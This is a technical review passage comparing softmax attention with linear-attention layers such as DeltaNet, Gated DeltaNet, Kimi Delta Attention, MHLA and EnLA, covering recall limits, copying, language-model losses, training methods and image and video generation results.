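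### Why every fixed state fails at some length

A better readout would raise the limit but not remove it. Whatever the update rule, a state of B bits has at most 2^B configurations. There are V^L strings of L tokens, so once V^L exceeds 2^B, some strings must lead to the same configuration. The model then behaves identically for all of them and can copy at most one correctly. Jelassi and colleagues conclude that the share of random strings a model copies without error is below 2^B/V^L. Once V^L exceeds 2^B, each further token divides this bound by V.

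For a layer with 131,072 entries of 16 bits, B is about 2.1 million. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the bound allows perfect copying of up to about 140,000 tokens, roughly 37 times as many as plain linear attention copied. The bound does not apply to softmax attention because its key-value cache grows with the string.

Recall has a similar limit because, as in the task of comparing documents, the state must already contain the answer to every query that may follow. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that the state needs at least one bit per pair even if every value is 0 or 1, and *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) proves that the number of bits must grow in proportion to the length of the input. Koren and colleagues prove that with V possible values, the requirement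 grows as the number of pairs times log V. These bounds apply to any way of updating a fixed-size state, including forget gates and the delta rule.

The bounds are far from binding at the lengths tested. Storing 4,096 values of 14 bits takes 57,344 bits, which would fit in 3,584 two-byte numbers. The layer that recalled 84 percent of the values had 131,072 such numbers.

### Capacity that training does not reach

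A successful run proves that a layer can hold a certain number of items. A layer with enough room can still fail because it never learned to store them, so a failed run is much weaker evidence about capacity.

Boesch and Wee tested very small models. Their Gated DeltaNet with a convolution could recall nearly all of 32 pairs, but when they gave it only four pairs, followed by distracting tokens and then a query, it scored 2.1 percent, no better than chance. The distance hardly mattered, since the model failed even at the shortest length they tried. A softmax model solved the task. The Gated DeltaNet reached 100 percent when they trained it with the query close to the pairs at first and farther away later. With this gradual schedule, 7 of 10 runs learned the task, compared with 1 of 10 without it.

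Jelassi and colleagues found a similar gap at a larger scale when they trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The softmax transformer needed about one hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. Limited storage cannot explain the difference, because a string of 300 letters carries only about 1,400 bits, which 45 numbers of 32 bits could hold. When they trained on strings of up to 50 letters and tested on longer ones, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost at once, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. The measure is strict, because one wrong letter makes the whole string count as an error. Still, the fixed-state models had learned to copy strings of a certain length rather than a general procedure for copying.

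The figure of 3,442 pairs therefore describes a layer that could use its whole state for one task and was trained only on that task. A layer in a language model must also use its state to track topic, syntax and style, and recall helps predict only a small share of the tokens in its training text. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that a DeltaNet language model with the same state size in every layer did not reliably copy from its context after ordinary training, although a softmax model did.

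## Language models trained side by side

Several groups have trained softmax and linear language models on the same text with the same budget. The best linear models match or beat the softmax models on average loss, but they do clearly worse on a small group of tokens that repeat something rare from much earlier in the text.

### Averages barely separate the models

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*. They trained 72 models on educational web text, half with 340 million parameters on 20 billion tokens and half with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. For each of six kinds of linear layer, one model had only linear layers, and others had one softmax layer for every 24, 12, 6 or 3 linear layers.

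The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on six standard tests, which include science questions, everyday reasoning and guessing the last word of a passage. For each kind of layer, it shows the mix of linear and softmax layers that did best.

| Linear layer | State and forgetting | 340 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGRN | One vector, a forget gate per entry | 44.8 (6:1) | 55.9 (6:1) |
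| RetNet | Matrix, one fixed rate of forgetting | 43.6 (24:1) | 54.7 (6:1) |
| Gated linear attention | Matrix, a forget gate per feature | 44.1 (6:1) | 55.1 (3:1) |
| HGRN-2 | Matrix, a forget gate that also supplies the key | 45.6 (6:1) | 56.5 (6:1) |
| DeltaNet | Matrix, delta rule | 44.1 (6:1) | 55.3 (6:1) |
| Gated DeltaNet | Matrix, delta rule and one forget gate | 44.2 (no softmax) | 56.5 (24:1) |
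| Softmax only | Key-value cache | 44.4 | 54.8 |

Models of the same size all score within two points of each other. The comparison slightly favors the linear layers, because each of their scores is the best of five mixes, while softmax attention had a single design. HGRN stores only a vector but scores about as well as layers that store a matrix, so doing well on these tests apparently takes little memory.

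Recall depends heavily on the mix of linear and softmax layers. Wang and colleagues measured it with RULER, a set of tests in which a model has to find, trace or count items in a long text. They report scores only for the larger models, because the smaller ones showed hardly any recall. Models with only linear layers scored between about 10 and 35 out of 100, and the softmax model scored about 42. Scores rose with the share of softmax layers, and most designs came close to 42 or passed it at a ratio of 3:1. RetNet's recall stayed poor even with softmax layers added.

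Going from 24 linear layers per softmax layer to 3 nearly doubled the recall score but changed accuracy on the standard tests by less than a point. A developer who chose the ratio by average loss would therefore have no reason to add softmax layers. Wang and colleagues attribute the better recall of Gated DeltaNet and HGRN-2 to those models' control over forgetting, but they ran no ablations to test this. All the models in the study had a context of 4,096 tokens.

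Cerruti and colleagues measured loss and training speed more closely, but ran no recall tests. They trained models of about 350 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, adjusting the number of layers to keep the parameter counts within about 2 percent of each other. They also compared AdamW, the usual optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes), with the newer Muon. In the hybrid models, softmax attention typically replaces every third linear layer. Speed is relative to the fastest model, and lower loss is better.

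| Attention layers | Loss with AdamW | Loss with Muon | Training speed with AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 2.413 | 2.349 | 81.7% |
| DeltaNet | 2.382 | 2.334 | 91.9% |
| DeltaNet, hybrid | 2.348 | 2.299 | 87.0% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 2.433 | 2.397 | 100.0% |
| Gated DeltaNet, hybrid | 2.356 | 2.321 | 90.5% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 2.452 | 2.415 | 81.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2, hybrid | 2.379 | 2.345 | 83.3% |
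| Kimi Delta Attention | 2.347 | 2.290 | 73.6% |
| Kimi Delta Attention, hybrid | 2.328 | 2.273 | 74.4% |

Two of the four purely linear models, DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, had a lower loss than softmax attention with both optimisers. The differences from softmax were 0.02 to 0.07 nats, about as much as switching to Muon lowered each model's loss. Adding softmax layers lowered the loss in all eight comparisons, by about 0.02 nats for Kimi Delta Attention and 0.07 to 0.08 for the two Gated DeltaNets.

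The order of the linear layers is less certain than the table suggests, because each figure comes from one run. Lindqvist and Orvieto compared models of similar size trained on the same kind of text and found Gated DeltaNet slightly better than DeltaNet on ordinary tokens, whereas DeltaNet is ahead in the table. Kimi Delta Attention came first among the linear layers in both studies.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, can also reverse a ranking. Cerruti and colleagues trained DeltaNet models with 1.3 billion parameters at two rates. At 0.00036 the hybrid had a lower loss than the pure model (2.066 against 2.085), but at 0.00015 the pure model had the lower loss (2.063 against 2.109). In short test runs with AdamW, the linear layers did best near a rate of 0.001 and softmax attention near 0.0003. The recorded rate for Gated DeltaNet with AdamW in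 the main runs was 0.0003, so the table may understate its performance.

The speed differences are small for texts of 4,096 tokens. Wang and colleagues calculate that a Gated DeltaNet layer with heads of dimension 64 needs one sixteenth of the arithmetic of a softmax layer at this length. Cerruti and colleagues found that the whole model trained only 22 percent faster, partly because its feed-forward layers and other parts need the same computation either way. At 32,000 tokens, a training step of the hybrid took 1.56 seconds, less than half as long as with softmax attention but much longer than with pure Gated DeltaNet.

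### The tokens that differ

The main weakness of the linear models affects so few tokens that it barely shows in averages. Lindqvist and Orvieto compared their softmax model of 340 million parameters with four linear models of the same depth and width. They looked for tokens that complete a pair already seen in the same text, counting only pairs that occur at most 1,250 times in 10 billion tokens of the training corpus. A model is unlikely to have memorised such a rare pair in training, so it has to find the pair in the text.

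They also tracked single rare tokens and checked whether the same token came before the first and second appearances of each. The table gives the softmax loss in nats and how much higher or lower each linear model's loss was.

| Tokens | Count | Softmax | DeltaNet | Gated linear attention | Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 15.7 million | 2.39 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
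| Repeated rare pairs | 273,070 | 0.89 | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| Repeated rare pairs, 1–511 tokens back | 226,922 | 0.77 | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Repeated rare pairs, 512 or more back | 46,148 | 1.45 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.39 | +0.33 |
| Rare token, 512 or more back, new preceding token | 3,541 | 5.36 | +0.15 | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Rare token, 512 or more back, same preceding token | 3,158 | 2.41 | +0.66 | +0.85 | +0.63 | +0.52 |

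On the 98.3 percent of tokens in the first row, the linear models' loss is within 0.04 nats of softmax attention's. The repeated rare pairs make up the other 1.7 percent and barely affect the average, so Kimi Delta Attention has a lower average loss than softmax attention even though it is worse at recall.

The linear models fall furthest behind softmax attention when the correct token was first mentioned at least 512 tokens back and the preceding token is the same as it was then. Their loss is 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher, so they typically give the correct token only 43 to 59 percent of the probability that softmax attention gives it. An induction head helps here because the preceding token is an exact cue for finding the earlier mention. When the preceding token is different, softmax attention lacks this cue too. Its loss is above 5 nats, and the linear models are at most 0.20 nats worse.

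Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, found a similar pattern in three other models of about a billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, trained on the same data. One had softmax attention in every layer, one had Gated DeltaNet in every layer, and the third had three Gated DeltaNet layers for each softmax layer. The pure softmax and pure Gated DeltaNet models had about the same average loss late in training, but on tokens that complete a repeated run of five tokens, the pure Gated DeltaNet model's loss was consistently 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than that of either other model.

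Li and Merrill compared the models on the kinds of word where hybrids do best, mostly nouns, verbs and other content words, after removing every token that continues a repeated run of text. The pure Gated DeltaNet model beat the softmax model, and the hybrid beat both.

Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, two larger models with seven billion parameters each, were trained in closely matched ways. The hybrid's loss was 0.038 nats lower on content words and 0.024 lower on function words such as "the" and "of". Its advantage shrank towards zero on repeated runs of up to 16 tokens and was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones. To close a bracket, a model has to look back for the one still open, and softmax attention does this well.

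Li and Merrill suggest that the recurrent layers help a model keep track of changing facts. If a program sets a, b and c to 1, 2 and 3 and then swaps a and c, the model must update its record to know that a is now 3. The idea has some theoretical support. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a softmax model with a fixed number of layers cannot follow arbitrarily long chains of such updates, while some versions of DeltaNet can. In synthetic tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which of two people had a certain attribute, and the softmax model was better at closing brackets. Li and Merrill say it is still a hypothesis that this kind of tracking explains the gains on ordinary nouns and verbs.

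### Questions and exact cues

Lindqvist and Orvieto found almost no gap between softmax attention and Kimi Delta Attention on four question-answering tests in which the passage comes before the question. Softmax attention averaged 29.3 percent and Kimi Delta Attention 30.2. The gap was large on two tests of extracting particular facts from web pages and from documents of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where softmax attention averaged 52.1 percent and Kimi Delta Attention 21.0.

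An extraction prompt might end in "director:", much as the web page puts it, but the questions are usually worded differently from the passage. For example, a passage from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, contains "Goblin King (played by David Bowie)", while the prompt is "The singer who played the Goblin King Jareth in the film 'Labyrinth' was". To supply an exact cue, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the prompt with the four words just before the answer in the passage.

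A model may also answer from what it learned in training, without using the passage. To rule this out, the researchers replaced every occurrence of the answer with a random phrase of similar length, so that "David Bowie" became "Syrup Check". They then counted how often the model gave the replacement. The table lists the tests by the typical length of their texts.

| Test | Tokens | Softmax, original prompt | Kimi Delta Attention, original prompt | Softmax, exact words | Kimi Delta Attention, exact words |
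|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions) | 309 | 7.0% | 6.6% | 54.1% | 38.8% |
| TriviaQA (questions) | 346 | 16.4% | 14.4% | 73.8% | 60.3% |
| SWDE (web pages) | 1,302 | 37.0% | 11.2% | 59.0% | 25.3% |
| Natural Questions | 1,832 | 9.0% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 12.1% |
| FDA documents | 2,271 | 52.0% | 5.7% | 71.2% | 6.7% |

With the original TriviaQA prompt, the two models looked equally good because both seldom followed the edited passage. They still gave the original answer in 13 to 15 percent of cases, about as often as Kimi Delta Attention did without a passage. With the exact-words prompt, both followed the passage far more often, and softmax attention led by 13 points.

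Kimi Delta Attention also gains a lot from the exact cue on TriviaQA and DROP, which have short texts. On the three tests with longer texts, it scores less than half as high as softmax attention with the exact words. This fits the token-level losses, where the linear models got much worse with distance. The tests also differ in subject and format, so length may not be the whole explanation. A replacement phrase that makes no sense as an answer is also harder to produce than the real one, which lowers both models' scores.

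### Too little memory or the wrong training

The recall tests suggest that storage does not limit these models, because a single layer of the same size can learn to retrieve thousands of pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore tested the language models themselves on copying.

Each pretrained model read a passage of ordinary text followed by the same passage again, and was scored on the share of tokens in the second copy that it predicted correctly. At every step the model received the correct earlier tokens, so it could guess many tokens without remembering the passage. For DeltaNet, the only linear attention model in this test, such guessing gets about 50 percent of the tokens right.

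On passages of 2,048 tokens, softmax attention predicted 95.4 percent of the copy and DeltaNet 56 percent. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet was close to guessing, and softmax attention fell to 33 percent because the copy then extended beyond the 4,096-token length used in training.

Lindqvist and Orvieto trained both models further on copying passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet then predicted 99.8 percent of the copy and softmax attention predicted 100 percent. DeltaNet did better on longer passages, predicting 62 percent at 16,384 tokens, while softmax attention fell to 3 percent at 8,192. More training on longer passages raised DeltaNet to 98 percent at 16,384 tokens.

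The model's state stayed the same size throughout, so it had enough room before the extra training too. At the 0.4 bits per entry that single layers reached in the copying tests, the model's 20 layers of 131,072 entries could hold roughly a million bits in total. That is more than the 245,000 or so bits in 16,384 tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary.

However, copy training cut accuracy on text without an earlier copy from 49.4 to 22.4 percent. A model trained this way can reproduce its input but no longer predicts ordinary text well, so the experiment shows only that the architecture can learn to copy.

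One plausible reason DeltaNet did not learn to copy by itself is that ordinary text seldom repeats rare pairs. That cannot be the only reason, because softmax attention learned to copy from the same text. Linear attention seems to need more examples to learn the same skill, as fixed-state models did in the random-string tests of Jelassi and colleagues.

### Training for recall without giving up on language

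If examples of recall are too scarce, a developer can add more or give the existing ones more weight. Lindqvist and Orvieto tried both, without changing the models or the number of tokens or training steps.

Their first method, sentence repetition, copies stretches of whole sentences to a later point in the same text. The stretches average 64 tokens, and the copies make up about 10 percent of the text. The model still predicts each next token, but it can now predict the repeated sentences by looking back. The copying raises the share of repeated rare pairs from 1.7 to 2.9 percent.

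The second method changes how much each token counts in the training loss. The model scores every token twice, once with the full text and once with a window of at most 512 tokens. If p_full and p_short are the probabilities it gives the correct token in the two cases, the token's weight is

w = min(p_full / p_short, 5) if p_full / p_short > e, and otherwise w = 1

where e is about 2.72. Tokens with fewer than 128 tokens of context in their window also get a weight of 1, because a poor prediction there may only reflect the short window. The loss is the weighted average over all tokens. For example, a token with probability 0.6 given the full text and 0.1 given the window has a ratio of 6, and its weight is 5. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, its weight is 3, and if they are 0.2 and 0.1, the ratio of 2 is below the threshold and the weight stays at 1.

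This method can reinforce only what the model has begun to learn. If the model does not yet use a distant clue, the two probabilities are equal and the token gets no extra weight.

The method is a variant of an earlier one, LongCE, which has no threshold and so also changes the weight of tokens that gain or lose only slightly from the longer context. For Kimi Delta Attention, LongCE raised the loss on held-out text by 0.087 nats, while the version with the threshold raised it by 0.033 and improved recall about as much. Giving repeated rare pairs five times the weight lowered the loss on those pairs but helped much less on the extraction tests.

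Lindqvist and Orvieto applied the methods in the last fifth of training. In one more run, they trained Kimi Delta Attention with both methods from the start. The table compares it with softmax attention on the original prompts. Perplexity is the mean for two collections of text, and lower is better.

| Training | Extraction, Kimi Delta Attention | Extraction, softmax | Questions, Kimi Delta Attention | Questions, softmax | Perplexity, Kimi Delta Attention | Perplexity, softmax |
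|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.0% | 52.1% | 30.2% | 29.3% | 27.8 | 30.7 |
| Sentence repetition | 31.1% | 58.2% | 30.7% | 28.3% | 28.2 | 31.4 |
| Loss reweighting | 29.5% | 60.7% | 35.2% | 33.4% | 29.2 | 31.6 |
| Both, last fifth | 39.1% | 65.4% | 35.1% | 36.1% | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| Both, from the start | 48.9% | not tested | 36.2% | not tested | 29.6 | not tested |

On average across the four linear models, combining the two methods raised extraction scores by 18.5 points and question-answering scores by 5.2, but worsened perplexity by 2.0. Kimi Delta Attention trained with both methods from the start reached 48.9 percent on extraction, close to the 52.1 percent of softmax attention with standard training.

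However, the softmax model also improved by 13 points on extraction when it had both methods. The average extraction gap between the linear models and a softmax model trained the same way shrank only from 36 to 31 points. Nobody has reported results for a softmax model trained with both methods from the start, which would be the fair comparison for the 48.9 percent.

The losses on individual tokens support the same reading. For rare pairs repeated after 512 tokens or more, using both methods together brought the losses of all four linear models 0.03 to 0.15 nats below that of the standard softmax model. The same training lowered the softmax model's own loss by 0.37 nats, so the linear models were still 0.22 to 0.34 nats worse than it. Without the two methods, the gap had been 0.33 to 0.56 nats. Better training thus removed roughly a third of the gap at long distances but changed it little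 at short distances.

Ordinary prediction becomes modestly worse. When both methods were used in the last fifth of training, the held-out loss of Kimi Delta Attention rose from 2.344 to 2.398 nats. This increase of 0.054 is nearly as large as the advantage over softmax attention that Cerruti and colleagues measured for the same kind of layer. Adding more repeated text helps little. Raising its share from 10 to 22 percent added one point on extraction and doubled the increase in loss, and recall was worse at 58 percent than at 22.

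The same repetition seems to help more when it starts early. In smaller models with 62 million parameters, 10 percent repetition throughout training improved accuracy with exact cues by 21 points, compared with 8 points when it began in the last tenth of training. Both raised the loss by 0.029 nats. All of these comparisons use one run per setting.

### Finding one fact in a long text

Results were less even on tests where a model has to find one hidden fact, the needle, in a long filler text. Lindqvist and Orvieto used numbers, long random identifiers or pairs of words as needles. They scored whole answers and, separately, the share of answer tokens the model predicted correctly when given the correct preceding tokens.

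With Kimi Delta Attention, training with both methods from the start raised whole-answer accuracy from 37 to 54 percent with the standard prompt, and from 53 to 84 percent when the prompt was the exact words before the hidden fact. Using the methods only in the last fifth of training gave 39 percent with the standard prompt and 67 percent with the exact words. These accuracies are averages over texts of about 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

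Some individual results dropped sharply. When the prompt ended in a colon, Gated DeltaNet's accuracy at finding a number hidden in 4,000 tokens of ordinary prose fell from 72 to 4 percent after training with both methods. With the exact words as a prompt, its accuracy rose from 62 to 88 percent, so the model had kept the number but failed to retrieve it with the other prompt. The Kimi Delta Attention model trained with both methods from the start scored 99, 40 and 97 percent on this task at 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens with the standard prompt. The low score at 4,000 tokens cannot come from the state filling up, because the score was high again at 8,000.

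Accuracy is much higher per token than on whole answers because one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. At 96 percent accuracy per token, a model gets all of 20 tokens right only about 44 percent of the time. At 4,000 tokens, the same Kimi Delta Attention model predicted 96 percent of the tokens in the long identifiers when it received the correct earlier ones, but with the standard prompt it produced the whole identifier only 12 percent of the time. Softmax attention went from 19 to 87 percent on this task after training that used both methods only in the last fifth.

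The hardest tests fill the text with many sentences like the one that holds the answer, so the model has to pick one key out of many similar ones. With an exact cue, softmax attention scored up to 99 percent on the easier of two such tests and 62 percent on the harder one. Every linear model, including those trained for recall, stayed near zero on both tests at every length and with every prompt.

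## Image models: measuring the attention maps

An image model cuts a picture into square patches and treats each one as a token. In the image generators compared below, a picture of 256 × 256 pixels becomes 256 tokens and one of 4096 × 4096 becomes 65,536. Most image models process all the patches at once, without a causal mask, so the same finished state serves every patch. Much of the information relevant to a patch is in nearby patches, whereas a language model may have to retrieve a name from thousands of tokens back.

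Image models also make it easy to inspect the attention weights. Linear attention never computes these weights, but a researcher can calculate them afterwards by taking the similarity of every query with every key and dividing by the normaliser. This takes little computation for a few hundred tokens.

### How much weight stays nearby

Han and colleagues did this with DeiT-T, the small image classifier in which they had counted colliding queries. The model splits an image into 14 × 14 patches and adds one extra token, making 197 tokens in all. For each query, they added up the attention weights on the 3 × 3 block of patches around it. Equal weights would put 9/197, or 4.6 percent, on those patches. Both softmax and linear attention gave them more than that, especially in the early layers, and softmax attention gave them more than linear attention did.

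They then blocked some of the tokens in trained models and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one. The linear attention in this test subtracts the average similarity instead of dividing by the sum. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Tokens blocked for each query | Softmax | Linear, subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 70.0% |
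| 49 random tokens outside the 3 × 3 neighbourhood | 71.1% | 69.5% |
| The 7 × 7 patches around the query | 9.0% | 20.0% |

Both models lose much of their accuracy when nearby patches are blocked, but little when as many distant ones are. The softmax model loses more accuracy without nearby patches, which fits its stronger focus on them. Han and colleagues did not retrain the models after blocking the patches, so the test measures what these trained models rely on. A model trained without nearby patches might learn to classify images another way.

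### Rank and entropy

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the multi-state MHLA layer, measured the rank and entropy of the attention matrices in DeiT-T. This model uses no mask, so the limit of one pattern per feature applies to the whole linear attention matrix. The linear attention matrices had a rank no higher than the head dimension, which is 72 or less in the models they studied, while the softmax matrices had a higher rank.

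Averaged over 500 random samples, the entropy of linear attention was clearly higher than that of softmax attention. Its weights were therefore flatter even in a trained model, where the network could have learned queries and keys that sharpen them. MHLA had a much higher rank than the other linear versions, and its entropy was even lower than that of softmax attention.

MHLA can have low entropy without its queries selecting tokens precisely, because the coefficients that mix its blocks depend only on a query's position. Suppose 256 tokens form 16 blocks of 16. A query that spreads its weight evenly over all the tokens has an entropy of ln 256 = 5.55 nats. If the coefficients restrict it to one nearby block and it spreads its weight evenly there, the entropy falls to ln 16 = 2.77 nats, although the query has not been compared with any keys.

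### Confusing the queries on purpose

To test whether flat maps reduce accuracy, Han and colleagues gave softmax attention a limitation similar to that of linear attention. Before the softmax, they multiplied each query by a matrix, added an offset, applied ReLU and divided the result by its length, which makes many different queries identical. Accuracy fell from 72.2 to 69.9 percent, nearly the same as linear attention (69.8). As with their milder version of this test, the loss may come from flatter weights as well as from different queries becoming identical.

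The opposite experiment makes linear attention weights differ between queries. Han and colleagues replaced the division with a subtraction in Swin-T, an image classifier that normally computes softmax attention within small windows. The softmax version reaches 81.3 percent accuracy.

| Feature map | Dividing by the sum | Subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| Matrix and offset, then ReLU | 70.2% | 80.0% |
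| Leaky ReLU | 1.5% | 79.8% |
| None | 0.2% | 80.2% |

The last two rows involve negative similarities, which make training fail with the division but not with the subtraction.

The subtraction helped much less in DeiT-T, which reached 70.0 percent with it against 69.8 with ordinary linear attention. Most of the remaining improvement came from a local term. A small network computes nine weights from the average of all the tokens, and each patch adds the weighted values of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. This amounts to a small filter that is recomputed for each image, and it adds almost no computation.

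The filter also helped the model benefit from larger windows, which linear attention can use in Swin-T without extra computation. As the windows grew from 7 × 7 to 56 × 56 tokens, accuracy rose from 81.6 to 82.4 percent with the filter but stayed between 80.2 and 80.4 percent without it. Flat weights over a larger area apparently dilute the nearby information, which the filter restores.

The layer with both changes beat softmax attention in every model that Han and colleagues tried. Accuracy rose from 72.2 to 74.5 percent in DeiT-T, and from 79.8 to 80.2 percent in the larger DeiT-S, which had a quarter fewer parameters than the softmax version. These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of linear attention. The models differ in size, and the DeiT-T version has 6.5 million parameters instead of 5.7 million. The Swin-T model that reaches 82.4 percent also uses linear attention in only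 4 of its 12 blocks and keeps softmax attention in small windows in the other 8.

The advantage grows with image size. In object detection on 1280 × 800 pixel images, the PVT-L model with softmax attention scored 42.9 (higher is better) and needed 494 billion operations. The smaller PVT-S with the new linear layer scored 43.4 with 250 billion. PVT's softmax attention already shrinks the keys and values to save computation, so this is not a comparison with full softmax attention.

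### Nearby blocks instead of sharp queries

Zhang and colleagues get a similar gain with MHLA, which splits the tokens. In DeiT-T, it reached 75.8 percent accuracy, 6.0 points above plain linear attention and 3.6 above softmax attention, with the same number of parameters. At 512 × 512 pixels, it reached 78.3 percent, compared with 75.3 for the standard DeiT-T.

The coefficients that mix the blocks start out larger for nearby blocks and then change during training. When Zhang and colleagues froze them at their starting values, the model still reached 75.1 percent. Most of the gain therefore comes from a fixed preference for nearby blocks that does not depend on the image or the query. Starting from equal coefficients and training them gave 75.4 percent. The classifiers with MHLA also contain a 3 × 3 convolution over neighbouring patches, so the blocks do not account for all of the gain.

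### Generating images

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps, 250 in the experiments below. It computes attention again at every step. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images, and a lower FID is better.

In *EnLA*, Banerjee, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion transformers from scratch, changing only the attention. Zhang and colleagues had already run nearly the same comparison. The *EnLA* models range from DiT-S, with 33 million parameters, to DiT-XL, with 675 million. The table gives the FID for images of 256 × 256 pixels.

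| Study | Attention | DiT-S | DiT-L | DiT-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | Softmax | 68.6 | 23.1 | 19.7 |
| | Linear | 84.7 | 27.2 | 22.0 |
| | EnLA | 61.2 | 21.9 | 18.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Softmax | 68.4 | 23.3 | 19.5 |
| | Linear | 89.7 | 32.4 | 28.6 |
| | MHLA, blocks only | 76.4 | 25.4 | 20.3 |
| | MHLA with convolution and output gate | 59.8 | 21.4 | 19.2 |

The two studies report similar results for softmax attention but not for linear attention. At the largest size, plain linear attention is 2.4 points behind softmax attention in one study and 9.2 points behind in the other. Implementation details evidently matter a lot, so a single figure for the gap would be misleading.

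The blocks alone never quite match softmax attention here, though they come close in the largest model. The version that beats softmax attention at every size also has a convolution and a gate on its output. These additions help the small models most. In DiT-XL, adding the convolution without the gate worsened the FID from 20.3 to 22.8.

Plain linear attention falls further behind softmax attention when there are more tokens. At 512 × 512 pixels, DiT-S has four times as many tokens as at the lower resolution, and Banerjee and colleagues measured an FID of 126.4 with linear attention and 83.5 with softmax attention. The gap was 43 points, up from 16.

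### Does the map have to be sharp?

EnLA leaves the queries and the normaliser unchanged, but uses a small convolutional network to add a correction to the keys' features and another to the values before they enter the state. The corrections draw on neighbouring patches and on the other heads, and they can be negative, so a token may be subtracted from the output instead of added.

Banerjee and colleagues also drew attention maps. In one block of DiT-XL, plain linear attention spreads its weights over nearly the whole image, while softmax attention and EnLA concentrate them on patches near the query. Averaged over all heads and blocks, EnLA's weights have lower entropy than those of plain linear attention.

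Nearly all of EnLA's improvement in FID is available without its attention formula, which suggests that its sharper map is not the main reason it works. In another experiment from the same paper, the same small network was applied to the output of ordinary linear attention, where it cannot change the attention weights. DiT-S then reached an FID of 62.0, compared with 61.2 for EnLA and 84.7 without the network.

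Either mixing features at each position or convolving over neighbouring patches seems to be enough alone to produce the improvement, at least at this size. Removing only the convolution raised the FID slightly, from 61.2 to 61.3, and removing only the feature mixing raised it to 61.4. Differences of a few tenths may be chance.

A high-rank attention map is not necessary either. EnLA still has one state per head, so the rank of its map cannot exceed the number of features, yet it scores better than softmax attention. The limits on linear attention do appear in the measured maps of trained models, but these results suggest that generating an image of a few hundred tokens seldom requires a patch to single out one distant patch.

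The extra network also helps softmax attention, but less. It lowered softmax attention's FID in DiT-S from 68.6 to 65.1, which is still worse than EnLA's 61.2. Softmax attention reconstructed the clean image with slightly less error than EnLA at low noise levels, near the end of generation, but EnLA did better at high noise levels, where little of the image is visible.

### What the saving amounts to

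At 256 × 256 pixels, linear attention saves almost no computation, because attention over 256 tokens is a small part of the work. One pass through DiT-XL takes 118.7 billion operations with softmax attention, 115.7 billion with linear attention and 119.1 billion with EnLA.

Banerjee and colleagues timed EnLA against softmax attention running on a FlashAttention kernel, using an Nvidia H200 accelerator. At 2048 × 2048 pixels, or 16,384 tokens, EnLA processed 7.26 images per second and softmax attention processed 4.89. At 4096 × 4096, EnLA was 4.6 times as fast, processing 1.78 images per second compared with 0.39. EnLA ran without a specially optimised kernel and in higher precision, so the comparison probably understates its advantage.

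### Generators that use linear attention

SANA, an image generator from NVIDIA, uses linear attention with ReLU features in its self-attention layers. A 3 × 3 convolution in each feed-forward layer supplies local detail. NVIDIA reports that the results are comparable to those of softmax attention and that SANA generates images of about 4096 × 4096 pixels 1.7 times as fast. The smallest version, with 600 million parameters, produces a 1024 × 1024 image in under a second on a laptop GPU. Much of that speed comes from SANA's autoencoder, which compresses the image into one sixteenth as many tokens as a more common design and would also speed up softmax attention.

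Zhang and colleagues replaced SANA's attention with MHLA and reported that FID improved from 6.10 to 5.90. When Banerjee and colleagues repeated the swap on four other image datasets, MHLA improved on SANA in only one. SANA's convolutions may already provide most of the benefit that MHLA's blocks would add.

Videos have far more tokens than images. Zhang and colleagues took Wan2.1, an open video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, replaced its softmax attention and trained it further on clips of 81 frames, or 31,500 tokens. The score comes from VBench, a test of how good generated videos look and how well they match their prompts.

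| Attention in Wan2.1 | VBench score | Seconds per video |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 83.3 | 166 |
| Linear | 58.2 | 82 |
| MHLA | 82.6 | 81 |
| MHLA in two thirds of the layers | 83.8 | 103 |

The model with plain linear attention barely learned, and its videos largely failed to match the prompts. However, *SANA-Video* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator built around linear attention from the start, which makes videos of up to a minute at 720 × 1280 pixels. The paper reports quality competitive with Wan2.1 at one sixteenth of the generation time. Replacing only the attention in Wan2.1 halved the time, so most of the 16-fold speedup must come from other parts of the design.

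The newer models in the SANA family have moved away from the plain running sum. *SANA-WM* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a 2.6-billion-parameter generator that makes one-minute 720p videos and lets the user steer the camera. According to the paper, the plain sum gives old frames as much weight as recent ones, and over a minute the growing state makes the video drift and the training unstable. The model uses Gated DeltaNet and updates the state once per frame, since the patches within a frame have no natural order. Every fourth block uses softmax attention.

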